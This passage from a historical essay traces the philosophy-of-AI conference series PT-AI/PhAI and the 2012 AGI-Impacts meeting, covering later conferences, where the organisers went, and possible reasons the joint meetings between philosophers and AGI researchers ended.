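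By then the series had dropped "theory" from its name, and its plans gave less prominence to AI researchers, whom the first call had wanted in a central role. Philosophy of AI's *About the Journal* says the society's journal takes a broadly analytic approach to philosophical questions about AI. It argues that existing journals range too far beyond either AI or philosophy. The aim is sensible, but a journal with that focus is close to the opposite of a venue shared with engineers.

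The third PT-AI conference, held in Leeds in 2017, came closest to the subjects of AGI-Impacts. Its *General Information* listed "Risk to humanity & AI safety" as a theme. The organisers accepted 28 of 77 submissions for talks. The published volume includes a paper called "Friendly Superintelligent AI: All You Need Is Love" and another on the moral status of digital agents. In *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*, Müller (2018) noticed more work on ethics and machine learning than before, perhaps less on embodiment, and a feeling that the field had "entered the mainstream".

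The Leeds conference also produced some of the exchange that the Oxford organisers had hoped for. José Hernández-Orallo, who had co-written a paper on measuring social intelligence for AGI-12, was an invited speaker. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had handled the arrangements for AGI-Impacts, wrote a paper with 14 others on how to map different kinds of intelligence. In it, computer scientists and philosophers worked together on a problem Müller had complained about in 2014, that intelligence has no single scale.

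The series, now called PhAI, met in Gothenburg in 2021, Erlangen in 2023 and Amsterdam in October 2025. The Amsterdam meeting, the sixth conference, had 31 talks, none by anyone who had spoken at AGI-12. Many were about language models, including whether they can make assertions and whether their output is "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of talk produced without regard for truth. Markus Kneer gave a keynote on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on the values people intend. None of the titles included superintelligence or human extinction.

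Philosophers and engineers still meet, but increasingly at the engineers' conferences. In 2025, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, invited people from philosophy, computer science, cognitive science and political theory for "rigorous interdisciplinary dialogue". David Chalmers was one of its eight speakers. The invitation's wording is close to that used at Oxford in 2012, but the philosophers' counterparts are no longer AGI researchers.

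### Where the organisers and authors went

Müller left Oxford in 2015 and went on to Leeds, Eindhoven and then Erlangen, where he directs a centre for philosophy and AI research. IACAP, an association for computing and philosophy, credits him in *2025 Covey Award Winner* with leading and organising the philosophical community, editing the *Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, and writing the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. He also chairs the new society. Four of the six PT-AI conferences took place in cities where he was working at the time, which suggests that the series depended heavily on him.

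AGI-Impacts had no such person once FHI turned to other work. The institute closed in April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. Sandberg called his final report "an epitaph" and compared it to a manifesto written at the end instead of the beginning.

Some of the people who had spoken about risk in 2012 went to companies building AI or trying to make it safe, and others went to research centres that study it. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved to Cambridge to work on existential risk, and Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, where Potapov also worked, and chairs the AGI Society. Those who stayed with the AGI conferences were mainly people who had already been building AGI.

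### Why didn't it last?

The best-documented explanation for the end of the conferences is a shortage of money or staff time. FHI said it was busy, the Martin School's second grant covered only 2012 to 2014, and Müller's fellowship ended in 2015. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* treats the publication of *Superintelligence* as the institute's most notable achievement between 2011 and 2015, so much of its effort probably went into the book. The dates fit this explanation well, but nobody at the institute seems to have said publicly that this was why the conferences ended.

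A second reason, which requires more inference, is that people worried about AI want to reach whoever is likely to build it. In 2012 AGI researchers were almost the only group who said openly that they were trying. By 2015 companies with far more money were making progress with neural networks, and the Puerto Rico meeting included researchers from industry. A conference for AGI researchers alone would then have reached fewer of the people likely to build AI. This explanation is plausible, and the later history of AI supports the choice to look beyond AGI researchers, but MIRI still had papers at AGI-14 and AGI-15, so not everyone had drawn that conclusion.

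The two groups may also have had too little to discuss about risk. The AGI researchers mostly wanted to build AGI, while the philosophers at PT-AI mostly wanted to understand minds, and these interests look much the same in the programmes before and after 2012. Most of the AGI-12 audience chose to spend two afternoons at AGI-Impacts, so open hostility doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, but few of them went on to publish anything about risk.

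Müller wrote "We need to talk" in the 2016 book, but by then he meant the people who feared superintelligence and the people who doubted it would come. Both philosophers and AI researchers were divided among themselves on this question, so a conference that brought the two professions together could not have been enough to settle it.
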